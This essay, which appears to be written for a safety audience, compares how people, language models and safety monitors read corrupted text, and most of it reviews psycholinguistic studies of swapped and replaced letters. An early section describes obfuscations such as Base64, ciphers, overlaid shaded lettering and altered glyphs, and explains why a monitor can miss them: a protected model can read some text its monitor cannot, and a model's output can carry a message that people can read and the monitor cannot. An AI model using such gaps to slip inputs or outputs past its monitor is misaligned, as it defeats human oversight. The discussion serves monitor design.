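# What human reading of corrupted text predicts about the obfuscated text that language models understand

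## People, language models and monitors as readers of corrupted text

Corrupted text is writing whose letters, spacing or characters depart from the standard form while the intended message stays the same. People can read much of it. The best-known demonstration is an email that circulated in September 2003, written largely in scrambled words. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Most people could read its line "The rset can be a toatl mses and you can sitll raed it".

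The email credited the finding to Cambridge University, but nobody there had made it. A researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a Cambridge laboratory with a large group working on language, knew of no one in the city who studied the subject. Healy posted a copy in *Word Salad* (2003) that named only "an Elingsh uinervtisy", so someone probably added Cambridge as the text spread. The closest real research came from Nottingham, where Rawlinson ran some 36 small experiments with adults and children for a doctoral thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (1976). Rawlinson concluded that people identify the middle letters of a word largely without regard to their position.

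The email's rule is false, as is its stated origin. If only the first and last letters fixed a word's identity, nobody could tell *salt* from *slat*. The Cambridge researcher also scrambled some news sentences by the same rule, and one of them began "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet". Most readers will need a moment to work out that this says "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient". The email is easier to read because its scrambling is mild. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, eight of the fifteen words in the "toatl mses" sentence are intact, most of them short grammatical words that preserve the sentence's structure. The swaps mostly involve neighbouring letters and keep the sound of the word, none of them happens to spell a different word, and the topic makes the next word easy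 to guess. The effect also varies by language. Two correspondents who sent the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit (2003) Finnish versions found them very difficult to read.

It is still true that readers cope better with disorder in the middle of a word than at its ends. But *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), which called the Cambridge story a hoax, measured a loss of about 11 percent in reading speed even for swaps inside the word. Readers also often miss errors. Baker (2003), in *Spelling matters?*, unscrambled the email letter by letter and got "researchch" and "importent", two misspellings that few people can have noticed under the scrambling. This is silent correction, which means reading a corrupted word as the intended one without noticing that it was corrupted.

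### Three readers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also read much corrupted text. This matters for safety because many of these models work alongside a monitor, a separate classifier or model that judges whether their inputs or outputs are harmful. The language model being checked is called the protected model. A corrupted text may therefore be read by a person, a protected model and a monitor. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people read such text, and the question is how well those measurements predict what the protected model and the monitor can read.

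Language models may not read corrupted text the way people do. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that Llama models recovered the meaning of scrambled words almost entirely from the letters rather than the surrounding sentence. They say people use context when the letters are not enough, but they took this claim from earlier literature and did not test people on the same material, so the comparison is only suggestive.

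Here, a distortion is a change to the written form of a text that keeps its intended message the same. An invariance is a reader's ability to recover the same meaning despite a given distortion. Invariances depend on the reader, so a person may still understand a text after two letters are swapped even if a monitor does not. For each distortion, we need to know whether the person, the protected model and the monitor can each read the result. Four of the possible combinations recur often.

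| Person | Protected model | Monitor | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | A text message with one typing slip |
| Reads it | Does not | Does not | Soft, shaded lettering behind sharper print |
| Does not | Reads it | Does not | Text in Base64, the encoding that email programs use for attachments, checked by a monitor that cannot decode it |
| Reads it | Reads it | Does not | A swear word with a digit in place of a letter, checked against a list of banned words |

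People can read some corrupted text that models cannot, which tends to surprise people because current models read print so well. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one phrase, drawn in thin sharp outline, lies over another formed by soft shading. Ten participants read both phrases correctly in 96 percent of the images. Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually read the outlined phrase, but none read the shaded one correctly in more than 1 percent of cases, even when the prompt explained that it was there and how to look for it. When the researchers shrank the images until the sharp lines vanished, the same models read the shaded phrase at least 93 percent of the time. The models can therefore recognise soft letters but fail when sharp ones lie over them. İncidelen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that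 watermarks and stamps on ordinary documents may cause the same problem. The weakness is not limited to one font. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports a severe drop in model performance on Chinese characters and English words that Zhang, Xu and colleagues had cut up, recombined or overlaid, and that people could still read.

Base64 is the opposite case. It turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols that people can't read by sight, but *base64bench* found that several models could decode it without tools or written reasoning.

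A list of banned words is about the crudest kind of monitor. A better one would catch the digit in the swear word, but better monitors have the same kind of gap in other places. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, found that models made more mistakes in judging whether Chinese posts were harmful when the characters' shapes were altered, although people could still identify nearly every altered character. Their test separates reading the visible characters, recovering the message, and judging it, because a single verdict doesn't show which step went wrong.

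### Text going in and text coming out

Which of these gaps is dangerous depends on whether the text is going to the model or to the user. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses one classifier for the text that users send in and another for the model's replies. The second has to work while the reply is still appearing, and the developers chose a somewhat less accurate design because it made this simpler. Other monitors check only inputs or only replies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which anyone can download and run, checks inputs.

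A monitor that screens inputs has to understand whatever the protected model understands. A harmful request does damage when the model understands it and acts on it, whether or not a person could read it. A Base64 request is therefore a risk if the model decodes it and the monitor does not, while the shaded phrase in the picture is harmless as input to a model that cannot see it. The quantity to track is the comprehension gap, the share of distorted texts that the protected model understands and the monitor does not.

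When a model's output is meant for a person, the monitor has to be able to read whatever that person can, so the shaded phrase matters here. If a model produced such a picture, perhaps by running a drawing program, a monitor that, like the model, couldn't read the phrase would pass a message that anyone looking at the screen could read. Human reading research applies directly to these outputs because it measures what people can read, but it applies to inputs only to the extent that models read like people.

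A monitor that blocks whatever looks odd can also block harmless text. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several models a harmless message in a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The message was a request to call the user Christopher if the model understood it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the safety filters paused the chat. An outside observer cannot tell whether the filters had decoded the message or reacted to its appearance, so a block of this kind is poor evidence that a monitor can read a text.

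### What a model reads instead of letters

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens are chunks of text from a list that the developers fixed in advance. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these chunks and replaces each one with a number. The model looks up a long row of values for each number and does all its computation on those values. Common words usually have their own token, while the tokenizer splits rarer strings into several.

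A misspelling can therefore change the units that the model reads. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *doctor*, which is a single token for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Swapping the last two letters produces *doctro*, which is two tokens, *doct* and *ro*. A person still sees the same six letters, but the model receives two numbers, neither of them the number for *doctor*, and has to combine the pieces into a representation of the word, a process that researchers call detokenization.

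Correctly spelled words aren't always split into the same tokens either. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, wrote *strawberry* with and without capitals, a leading space or attached punctuation, and counted 22 different tokens across the variants in GPT-4's tokenizer. The model has to learn that all these sequences represent the same word. But a very common misspelling may cause no disruption, since a tokenizer built from ordinary web pages can have a token for *teh*.

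Two models may split the same corrupted word into different tokens, so a monitor can misread text that the protected model understands. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models with similar designs and training data but different tokenizers. On simple questions with typing errors and similar noise, the models lost between 18 and 25 percent of their accuracy on average, depending on the tokenizer. Those differences are modest, but the models were otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them, and a real monitor usually differs from the model it protects in size and training too.

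### Quick reading and slow decoding

"Can read" covers two rather different ways of understanding corrupted text. A person reads *jugde* as *judge* at a glance, without trying. The same person can also work out that URYYB stands for HELLO in Sweigart's cipher, but only by counting through the alphabet letter by letter. Most psychological experiments measure reading only in the first sense.

Sweigart found that even "instant" models, which answer without extended reasoning, understood the cipher, so they could quickly read text that a person has to decode slowly. The three readers also differ in how much time they have. Somebody who wants a hidden message can spend an evening on it, while a monitor that checks a reply as it appears has very little time. A finding that people can or cannot read a distortion is therefore of limited use unless we know how long they had. The participants of İncidelen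 and colleagues, for instance, had no time limit and could view the images from any distance, so their 96 percent shows that the shaded phrase is legible, but not whether anyone reads it at a glance.

### How psychologists measure reading

The simplest measure of how much a distortion hinders reading is speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. If a distortion lowers that speed, it has made the text harder to read, even when the text felt easy.

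Reading speed alone does not show that the reader understood, so experimenters add comprehension questions. But a reader can answer a question about a sentence correctly without understanding every word in it. In the study by Rayner and colleagues, thirty students read sentences with swapped letters and answered the questions very accurately, yet half of them said there were a few words they had not understood.

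Eye-tracking shows that a reader's eyes rest on a spot for about a quarter of a second, a pause known as a fixation, and then jump seven to nine letters ahead. According to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, a review with a section on reading, 10 to 15 percent of the jumps go backwards, and readers skip about 30 percent of words. They can skip words because they pick up useful letter information from some 18 to 20 character spaces around the point they are looking at. When a text is hard, fixations generally become longer and more numerous, as *Guiding the Gaze* explains, and short backward jumps are another sign of difficulty. As a baseline for comparison with distorted text, Rayner and colleagues used normally spelled sentences such as "The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help". Their readers made an average of 10.4 fixations per sentence, each lasting 236 milliseconds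 on average, and 15 percent of the fixations followed a backward jump.

Unlike these measures, masked priming isolates the first, automatic moments of reading, before a reader can deliberately work anything out. In *Disentangling the Role of Deviant Letter Position on Cognate Word Processing*, each trial began with a row of hash marks for half a second, followed by a lowercase string (the prime) for 50 milliseconds and then a string in capitals (the target). Participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether the target was a word. People generally do not notice a prime shown this briefly, but they still respond sooner to TABLE after *table* than after *phone*. The size of the speed-up indicates how much of the target the prime had already called up, so corrupted primes can test invariance to corruption. People recognise USHER faster after *uhser* than after *ushre*, so even at this early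 stage, swapping middle letters disrupts reading less than swapping end letters.

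## What moved and replaced letters cost human readers

Swapping two neighbouring letters slows English readers a little when the swap is inside a word and considerably more when it is at the beginning. Replacing letters slows them much more than swapping them. Psychologists have measured these differences with eye-tracking, and the measurements give a first estimate of which corrupted texts a person can read comfortably.

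### Swapped letters

Rayner and colleagues made the basic measurements by having students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences. The researchers swapped two neighbouring letters in every content word (a noun, verb or other word that carries meaning) of more than four letters. This altered about 40 percent of the words and left short ones such as *the* and *not* intact. With swaps inside the words, one sentence read "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". Swaps at the ends of words turned *problem* into *problme*, and swaps at the beginnings turned it into *rpoblem*.

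| Position of the swap | Words a minute | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation | Fixations after a backward jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 255 | 10.4 | 236 ms | 15.0% |
| Inside the word | 227 | 11.4 | 244 ms | 17.6% |
| End of the word | 189 | 12.6 | 246 ms | 17.5% |
| Beginning of the word | 163 | 13.0 | 259 ms | 21.5% |

Reading speed fell by 11 percent for letter swaps inside words, 26 percent for swaps at the end and 36 percent for swaps at the beginning. Most of the delay came from extra fixations rather than longer ones. Swaps at the beginning raised the number of fixations by a quarter but their average length by only a tenth. It made no difference whether an inside swap came early in the word (*slove*) or late (*probelm*).

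The reading speeds may overstate how much swaps at the edges of words slow readers. Reading at 163 words a minute instead of 255 takes 56 percent more time, but multiplying the number of fixations by their average length gives an increase of only about 37 percent. A later experiment supports the lower figure. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019) tested the same kinds of swap on new readers. Their young adults took 9 percent longer to read sentences with swaps inside words, 27 percent longer with swaps at the end and 36 percent longer with swaps at the beginning. In both experiments, swaps inside words slowed reading least and swaps at the beginning slowed it most.

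These percentages describe whole sentences, in which most words were intact. Warrington and colleagues' sentences had about four altered words each, so each swap inside a word slowed their young readers by roughly 55 milliseconds, and each swap at the beginning by roughly 220, about the length of one fixation.

### Replaced letters

For *Reading mutilated text* (1975), Rayner and Kaiser replaced letters instead of moving them. According to a summary by Rayner and colleagues, similar-looking letters doubled the reading time when they were inside the word (*pncblem* for *problem*) or at its end (*problnc*), and multiplied it by two and a half at the beginning (*qroblem*). Letters that looked nothing like the originals tripled the reading time inside the word (*prkylem*) or at its end (*problky*), and quadrupled it at the beginning (*fyoblem*). Quadrupling the time would slow someone who normally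 reads 255 words a minute to about 64. Comprehension fell in every condition except the one with similar-looking letters inside the word.

People read a word with two letters swapped (*jugde*) more easily than one with two letters replaced (*jupte*), which psychologists call the transposed-letter effect. It shows that readers depend more on which letters a word contains than on their exact order. For example, people read *rpoblem*, which contains all seven letters of *problem*, far faster than *fyoblem*, which contains only five. Both strings have wrong letters in only the first two places, so they should be equally hard if readers checked the letters place by place.

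The same comparison shows that context alone is not enough. The rest of the sentence gives the same clues to a word whether its letters are out of order or replaced, so readers who relied only on those clues would do as well with *fyoblem* as with *rpoblem*.

This argument compares figures from experiments about thirty years apart, which weakens it. Rayner and colleagues do not say what share of the words Rayner and Kaiser altered. If it was more than 40 percent, Rayner and Kaiser's readers also had less intact context to help them, which would explain part of the gap.

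However, a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Man, Parker and Taylor (2024), in *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, recorded the eye movements of 54 native Chinese speakers as they read English sentences. One word in each sentence was either correct (*cheaply*), had two letters swapped (*chepaly*) or had two letters replaced (*chegely*). Readers spent longer on words with replaced letters than on words with swapped letters, and longer on words with swapped letters than on correct words. These differences appeared both in the first look at the word and in measures that include rereading.

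Context helps somewhat. Man and colleagues cite evidence that people identify words with swapped letters more easily in a meaningful sentence than on their own. But skill at reading altered text does not seem to come from better guessing. In Allington and Strange's *Effects of Grapheme Substitutions in Text*, fifteen good and fifteen poor fourth-grade readers read aloud passages with slightly altered words. The good readers were faster and misread fewer words, but their mistakes were no more likely to fit the text than the poor readers' mistakes.

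### Which swaps do the most damage

White, Johnson and colleagues (2008) also found that swaps at the beginning of a word disrupt reading most. Man and colleagues report that swaps disrupted reading more in rare words than in common ones. A reader may therefore have little trouble with a swap in *people* but struggle with the same kind of swap in an unfamiliar technical term.

Outer letters matter partly for a visual reason. A letter is harder to identify when other letters are close on both sides, which vision researchers call crowding, and the first and last letters of a word have a blank space on one side. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment in which Johnson and Eisler (2012) removed this advantage by filling the spaces between words with hash marks. The last letter then mattered no more than the inner ones, but the first letter still did. The last letter therefore seems to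 matter because of the space beside it, while the first also matters for some other reason. It may help readers narrow down the possible words, or readers may process letters from left to right, although other experiments are evidence against the left-to-right explanation.

The outer letters also matter when no letters have moved. Guérard and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the influence of letter position in reading normal and transposed texts*, review an experiment by Jordan and colleagues (2003) that used digital filtering to degrade some of the letters in a text. Degrading the first and last letters of words slowed readers more than degrading the inner letters. It also slowed them more than degrading the first two letters, so the last letter must itself help readers.

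Man and colleagues also report that Blythe, Johnson and colleagues (2014) found that readers looked longer at a word when the swapped letters were further apart. Readers also looked longer when a vowel was swapped with a consonant than when two vowels or two consonants were swapped.

A swap may do more harm if it crosses the boundary between meaningful parts of a word (morphemes). Rayner and colleagues report from earlier work that *susnhine*, where the swap crosses the boundary between *sun* and *shine*, is harder to read than *sunhsine*, where it stays within *shine*. Man and colleagues describe the research on such boundaries as mixed, so the role of morphemes is less certain than that of the first letter. They discuss a study by Cong and Chen (2022) that tested Chinese students on English words such as *golfer*. When the altered letters lay within *golf*, as in *gofler*, even early measures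 of reading showed that words with swapped letters were easier to read than words with replaced letters. When the altered letters crossed into the ending, as in *golefr*, this advantage appeared only in measures that include rereading.

### How often readers miss a swap

Half of the students tested by Rayner and colleagues missed a few words, but Warrington and colleagues checked understanding more closely. After the eye-tracking, they gave their 40 readers the same sentences again and asked them to circle any word they did not understand. Each reader saw roughly 250 swapped words. Thirty-one readers circled none of them, and the other nine circled one or two. The readers circled nine out of ten random strings such as *eoynam*, so they were not ignoring the task. They had answered 94 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, and swaps made no measurable difference to their accuracy.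 Their failure rate may be lower than that of Rayner's students partly because they were seeing the sentences for a second time.

Readers can understand a word with swapped letters and still notice the swap. Warrington and colleagues told their readers in advance that some letters might be mixed up and never asked them to point out the swaps, so the experiment doesn't measure how often readers corrected a swap without noticing it.

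Better evidence comes from tasks in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* (Lee, Pagán and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people took longer to reject strings with swapped letters than strings with replaced ones, and more often mistook them for words. Someone who accepts *mohter* has probably read it as *mother* without noticing the error. But these were quick decisions about isolated words, so we can't use them to calculate how often people miss such errors in ordinary reading.

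### Age, skill and second languages

Half of the readers in the study by Warrington and colleagues were 65 or older. They read more slowly than the young adults even when the spelling was normal, taking about 3.2 seconds per sentence instead of 2.5. Swapping letters inside words or at the ends slowed both groups by broadly similar amounts. Swaps at the beginning slowed the older readers by 47 percent and the young adults by 36 percent.

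A second experiment, with 40 new participants, traced this difference to rereading. As soon as a reader's eyes had moved past an altered word, the computer restored the correct spelling, so anyone who looked back saw a normal word. Swaps at the beginning now slowed the older readers by 30 percent and the young ones by 33 percent, a difference too small to be reliable. Older people seem to take in letter order at first sight much as young people do, but they reread more often and lose additional time doing so.

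Among skilled adult readers, ability makes little difference to how much more replaced letters disrupt reading than swapped ones. Lee and colleagues tested 100 students and university staff, who were 20 years old on average and had no known reading difficulties. While the reader's eyes were still on the preceding word, the next word appeared intact (*monkey*), with two letters swapped (*mnokey*) or with two letters replaced (*mrekey*). It changed to *monkey* as the eyes crossed an invisible boundary, a change that readers usually do not notice. Swapped letters disrupted reading less than replaced ones, and scores on tests of spelling, vocabulary, comprehension and working memory predicted very little about the size of the gap. The gap might vary more in a wider sample, since Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Kirkby and colleagues in which it was smaller for dyslexic adults.

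Studies of children conflict on whether swapped letters disrupt better or weaker readers more. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which swapping the second and third letters disrupted weaker readers more, while Man and colleagues describe one in which swaps affected the more skilled children more. Hasenäcker and Schroeder followed German pupils from the second to the fourth grade and concluded that even early readers tolerate some letters being out of order, and that this tolerance grows as they learn more spellings.

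People reading in a second language also tolerate swapped letters. The Chinese speakers tested by Man and colleagues grew up with a non-alphabetic script, yet they coped better with swapped English letters than with replaced ones. Their English vocabulary scores did not predict the size of this advantage. This is weak evidence that proficiency is irrelevant, because most of them were highly proficient and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

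### English and Hebrew

Tolerance for swapped letters depends heavily on the language of the text. In *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University* (2007), Velan and Frost tested people who read both Hebrew and English. Participants saw each sentence one word at a time, at 200 milliseconds per word (300 words a minute), and could not look back. They then had to reproduce the sentence with correct spelling. Half of the sentences had three words with swapped letters, as in "My sitser accused me of litfing some skitrs from her closet".

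Perea, Gatt and colleagues repeated this experiment with twenty students in Malta, who read Maltese and English. Their paper, *Are all Semitic languages immune to letter transpositions?*, reports both sets of results. The table gives the share of critical words that participants reproduced correctly.

| Participants | Language of the sentences | Correct spelling | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
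| Hebrew-English bilinguals | English | 86% | 84% |
| Hebrew-English bilinguals | Hebrew | 84% | 59% |
| Maltese-English bilinguals | English | 78% | 76.5% |
| Maltese-English bilinguals | Maltese | 81% | 81.5% |

Swapping letters lowered the Hebrew readers' scores by 25 percentage points in Hebrew but only two in English. The same people read both languages, so poor eyesight or weak reading skill could not explain the difference.

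Velan and Frost attribute the difference to the way Hebrew words are built. Like other Semitic languages, Hebrew forms many words by fitting a root of consonants into a pattern. In Maltese, which is also Semitic, *miktub* ("written") combines the root *k-t-b*, which relates to writing, with the pattern *mi--u-*. The pattern makes the other letters fairly predictable, so the few root consonants carry most of the information about which word it is. On this account, Hebrew readers identify a word by its root, so they need the root letters in the right order.

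Two later results support this explanation. Perea and colleagues report that when Velan and Frost swapped letters in Hebrew words of foreign origin, which have no root, performance fell by only about 4 percent. *The flexibility of letter-position flexibility*, an eye-tracking study of Hebrew, found that swapped letters greatly impaired the reading of words with Semitic structure, so the problem also occurs when words don't flash past on a screen. Priming experiments provide further support. *Letter-transposition effects are not universal*, by Velan and Frost, found that a prime with swapped root letters slowed people's responses to words from the original root.

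The Maltese result shows that roots alone do not make swapped letters hard to read. Perea and colleagues swapped two root consonants in each critical word, turning *libset* ("she put on") into *lisbet*, and found that the swaps did not impair reading. The 57 percent of swaps that produced another existing root did no more harm than the rest. But Maltese uses the Latin alphabet and writes all its vowels, whereas Hebrew usually leaves many of them out. Maltese has also borrowed much of its vocabulary and no longer forms new words from Semitic roots. Perea and colleagues conclude that Hebrew readers' difficulty with swaps comes from the language's writing system and word structure together.

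Whether a reader can still read text after a given corruption therefore depends on the writing system as well as the reader. The designer of a monitor cannot use English figures to determine which corrupted Hebrew replies a user could read.

### Distortions ranked by cost

The table below ranks distortions of English words by reading time, given as a multiple of the time for normal text. The figures for swaps combine the results of Rayner and colleagues with those for the young adults in the first experiment by Warrington and colleagues. The figures for replacements come from Rayner and Kaiser.

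| Distortion | Example | Reading time | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap inside the word | *probelm* | 1.1 times | High |
| Swap at the end | *problme* | 1.3 times | High |
| Swap at the beginning | *rpoblem* | 1.4 to 1.6 times | High |
| Similar-looking letters inside | *pncblem* | 2 times | No loss reported |
| Similar-looking letters at the end | *problnc* | 2 times | Reduced |
| Similar-looking letter at the beginning | *qroblem* | 2.5 times | Reduced |
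| Dissimilar letters inside or at the end | *prkylem*, *problky* | 3 times | Reduced |
| Dissimilar letters at the beginning | *fyoblem* | 4 times | Reduced |

The ranking is more reliable than the exact multiples. The examples of similar and dissimilar letters at the start of a word differ in more than appearance, since *qroblem* has one wrong letter and *fyoblem* has two. The swap figures come from students and other young adults, who read sentences in which most words were intact. Rayner and colleagues expected swaps to hinder reading more if every word had contained one.

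The readers in these eye-tracking experiments also had no time limit, so their high comprehension does not mean that they would have understood as much in a hurry. Velan and Frost's experiment with English sentences suggests that readers can cope with swaps inside words under a tight time limit, but it did not test swaps at the beginning or replaced letters. The swaps in the table involve only one pair of neighbouring letters per word, so they are much milder than internal scrambling, which can reorder all the letters between the first and the last.

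## How human readers code the letters of a word

Eye-tracking shows how much particular distortions disrupt reading, but nobody can test every way of corrupting a word. A theory of how readers represent a word's letters could cover the untested distortions, because it would predict how similar any corrupted string seems to the original. Psychologists have tested such theories mainly with masked priming, in which they flash an altered string just before the word.

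### The Form Priming Project

Most priming experiments are too small to distinguish between the theories. Adelman, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *A behavioral database for masked form priming*, point out that a typical experiment can detect only effects of about 10 milliseconds or more, while two leading theories made predictions that differed by 8 milliseconds on average. Combining small experiments doesn't solve this problem, because they differ in their participants, words and equipment.

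Researchers at 14 universities therefore ran one large experiment, the Form Priming Project. They chose 420 six-letter words without repeated letters and altered each in the same ways to make 28 kinds of prime. Each participant saw every word once, in capitals after a lowercase prime, and decided whether it was a word. The analysis covers 924 people, enough for a difference of about 3 milliseconds between two kinds of prime to be statistically reliable.

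The table gives some of the results, with DESIGN as the example. Each figure is how much sooner people responded than they did after six unrelated letters such as *cbhaux*, averaged over all 420 words.

| Prime | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| *design* | None | 42.7 ms |
| *desig* | Last letter missing | 34.2 ms |
| *desgin* | Two middle letters swapped | 31.4 ms |
| *pesign* | First letter replaced | 29.2 ms |
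| *edsign* | First two letters swapped | 29.0 ms |
| *mdesign* | Extra letter at the start | 26.7 ms |
| *des* | Half of the word missing | 25.8 ms |
| *desihn* | One middle letter replaced | 22.7 ms |
| *edisng* | Three neighbouring pairs swapped | 16.8 ms |
| *dewvgn* | Two middle letters replaced | 14.9 ms |
| *igndes* | Halves exchanged | 8.8 ms |
| *dngise* | Everything after the first letter reversed | 2.9 ms |
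| *dzbtkn* | Four middle letters replaced | 2.3 ms |

The transposed-letter effect was large here, with *desgin* speeding people up twice as much as *dewvgn*. Keeping only the first and last letters (*dzbtkn*) did not reliably help, which is further evidence against the rule in the Cambridge email.

Surprisingly, replacing a middle letter reduced priming more than replacing the first or last. A swap at the end (*desing*, 32.5 milliseconds of priming) reduced it no more than a swap in the middle, which conflicts with the finding that *uhser* primes USHER better than *ushre* does. The Form Priming Project is a much larger source, so its result deserves more weight.

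### Slots and letter pairs

The simplest theory gives each position in a word its own slot. *A backwards glance at words* (Davis and Lupker, 2017) uses the example of CAT, which a reader would store as C in slot 1, A in slot 2 and T in slot 3. An A in slot 1 is a different unit from an A in slot 2, so ACT shares only its T with CAT. The best-known early computer model of word recognition (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) coded letters this way.

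Under this theory, we compare two strings by counting the letters that are in the same slot in both. *Desgin* has D, E, S and N in the right slots, and *dewvgn* has D, E, G and N, so both score 4 out of 6. The theory therefore predicts equal priming, but people respond to the two strings differently. The theory fails even more clearly on *mdesign*. The extra letter pushes every other letter out of its slot, so the score is zero, yet the string speeds people up by 26.7 milliseconds.

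Open-bigram theories replace slots with ordered pairs of letters, which need not be adjacent. DESIGN contains 15 such pairs: five that start with D (DE, DS, DI, DG, DN), four with E, three with S, two with I, and GN. *Desgin* reverses only IG, so it keeps the other 14. *Dewvgn* keeps only the six pairs formed by D, E, G and N. These counts fit the human results well.

The same count also gives the wrong prediction for primes of *design*. *Edisng* reverses three pairs (DE, SI and GN) and keeps 12, while *pesign* loses the five pairs that involve D and keeps 10. *Edisng* should therefore be the better prime, but it produced a speed-up of only 16.8 milliseconds, compared with 29.2 for *pesign*.

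Published bigram models avoid this mistake by limiting the distance between the paired letters. In Grainger and van Heuven's model, as Adelman and Trifonova (2026) explain in *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, a pair counts only if at most two letters separate its members. DESIGN then has 12 pairs. *Pesign* keeps nine of them. *Edisng* keeps eight, because its swaps reverse three pairs and move E and G too far apart, so the model correctly rates *pesign* as more similar to DESIGN.

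| Prime | Letters in the right slot | All ordered pairs | Pairs within the distance limit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *desgin* | 4 of 6 | 14 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 31.4 ms |
| *pesign* | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 9 of 12 | 29.2 ms |
| *edisng* | 0 of 6 | 12 of 15 | 8 of 12 | 16.8 ms |
| *dewvgn* | 4 of 6 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 12 | 14.9 ms |
| *igndes* | 0 of 6 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 12 | 8.8 ms |
| *dngise* | 2 of 6 | 5 of 15 | 1 of 12 | 2.9 ms |

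Even with the limit, *igndes* scores twice as high as *dewvgn*, although *dewvgn* was the better prime. But a different kind of experiment also supports letter pairs. *Open-bigrams as orthographic processing units in Arabic* (Zeghli, Cauchi and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which people recognised ROCK more easily when pairs of its letters stood on either side, as in RO ROCK CK, than when unrelated pairs did. The pairs helped even when they swapped sides, as in CK ROCK RO, which slot coding does not obviously explain.

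### Letters in approximate positions

A third group of theories still codes single letters but makes their positions imprecise. The simplest is the overlap model, a slot code in which each letter occupies several slots, with strengths that follow a bell curve centred on its true position. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* uses the example of *badge*, where the D is strongest in the third slot and weakest in the first and fifth. In *desgin*, the G is in the fourth slot but also counts partly towards the fifth, its position in DESIGN. The V in *dewvgn* contributes nothing, so *desgin* is the better match.

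Spatial coding, which Davis developed, measures how far each letter has moved. Davis and Lupker work through *jugde* as a match for JUDGE:

1. The model compares each letter's position with the position it should have. J, U and E have not moved, D is one place late and G is one place early.
2. Each letter contributes a curve centred on the distance it has moved, so three curves lie at zero, one at +1 and one at −1.
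3. The model adds the curves together and takes the height of the highest point as the similarity score. The curves for D and G are wide enough to overlap with the other three and raise the peak.
4. Matching first and last letters add to the score.

In *jupte* the letters P and T contribute no curves, so the peak is lower. The method also works for *mdesign*, because all six letters of *design* have moved by the same distance and their curves pile up in one place. *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account* (Yin, Biscione and Bowers, 2023) reports a calculated score of 0.88 out of 1 for this string.

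However, their calculations also give *pesign* and *dewvgn* the same score, 0.75. *Dewvgn* has fewer correct letters, but the credit it gets for both outer letters makes up the difference. People responded much faster after *pesign*. The full spatial coding model, which adds competition between similar words to the basic score, puts *pesign* ahead.

The Bayesian reader, from Norris and colleagues, treats recognition as a problem of weighing noisy evidence. At first the reader has only a vague idea of which letters are present and where they are. As evidence arrives, the reader keeps updating the probability of each candidate word by Bayes' rule:

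P(word | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | word) × P(word)

The first term on the right is how likely the evidence would be if that word were on the page, and the second is how likely the word was beforehand. The reader responds when the probability of an answer passes a threshold such as 0.95. A prime helps because it supplies some of the evidence in advance. After a glimpse of *desgin*, the reader is still unsure of the letter order, so DESIGN remains a good explanation of what they saw. It is a worse explanation of *dewvgn*, because DESIGN has no W or V.

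If readers' uncertainty about the identity of letters combines with their uncertainty about position, swapping two letters that look alike, such as P and R, should disrupt recognition less than swapping two that don't, such as L and S. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* with Spanish words, using primes like *DERPESIÓN* for *depresión* and *EXPUSLIÓN* for *expulsión*. Primes with swapped letters had about the same advantage over primes with replaced letters for both kinds of pair. Readers therefore seem to register letter order after largely abstracting away from the letters' shapes. This result counts against versions of the Bayesian account in which uncertainty about shape carries over to position.

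### A test on reversed letters

Davis and Lupker reversed the inner letters of a word, which turns COMPUTER into *cetupmor*, because the theories disagree about the effect of this distortion. They compared it with *cifagnar*, which shares only its outer letters with COMPUTER. Under slot coding, the two strings match the word equally well, since each has two letters in place. Bigram models with a distance limit also predict no difference, because *cetupmor* keeps none of the permitted pairs. In a simulation, the Bayesian reader model predicted that people would respond 52 milliseconds sooner after *cetupmor* than after *cifagnar*. The spatial coding model predicted almost no effect in an ordinary priming experiment, because *cetupmor* is only moderately similar to the word.

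The ordinary experiment, with 24 students, found a difference of 4 milliseconds, too small to be reliable. This result is far from the Bayesian reader's prediction but fits those of the other models. Davis and Lupker then repeated the test on 32 students, this time flashing the target word for 33 milliseconds before the prime. Showing the target first means that even a moderately similar prime can have a measurable effect. People now responded 23 milliseconds sooner after *cetupmor* than after *cifagnar*. The spatial coding model had predicted a clear effect under these conditions, while the models based on slots and distance-limited pairs still predicted none.

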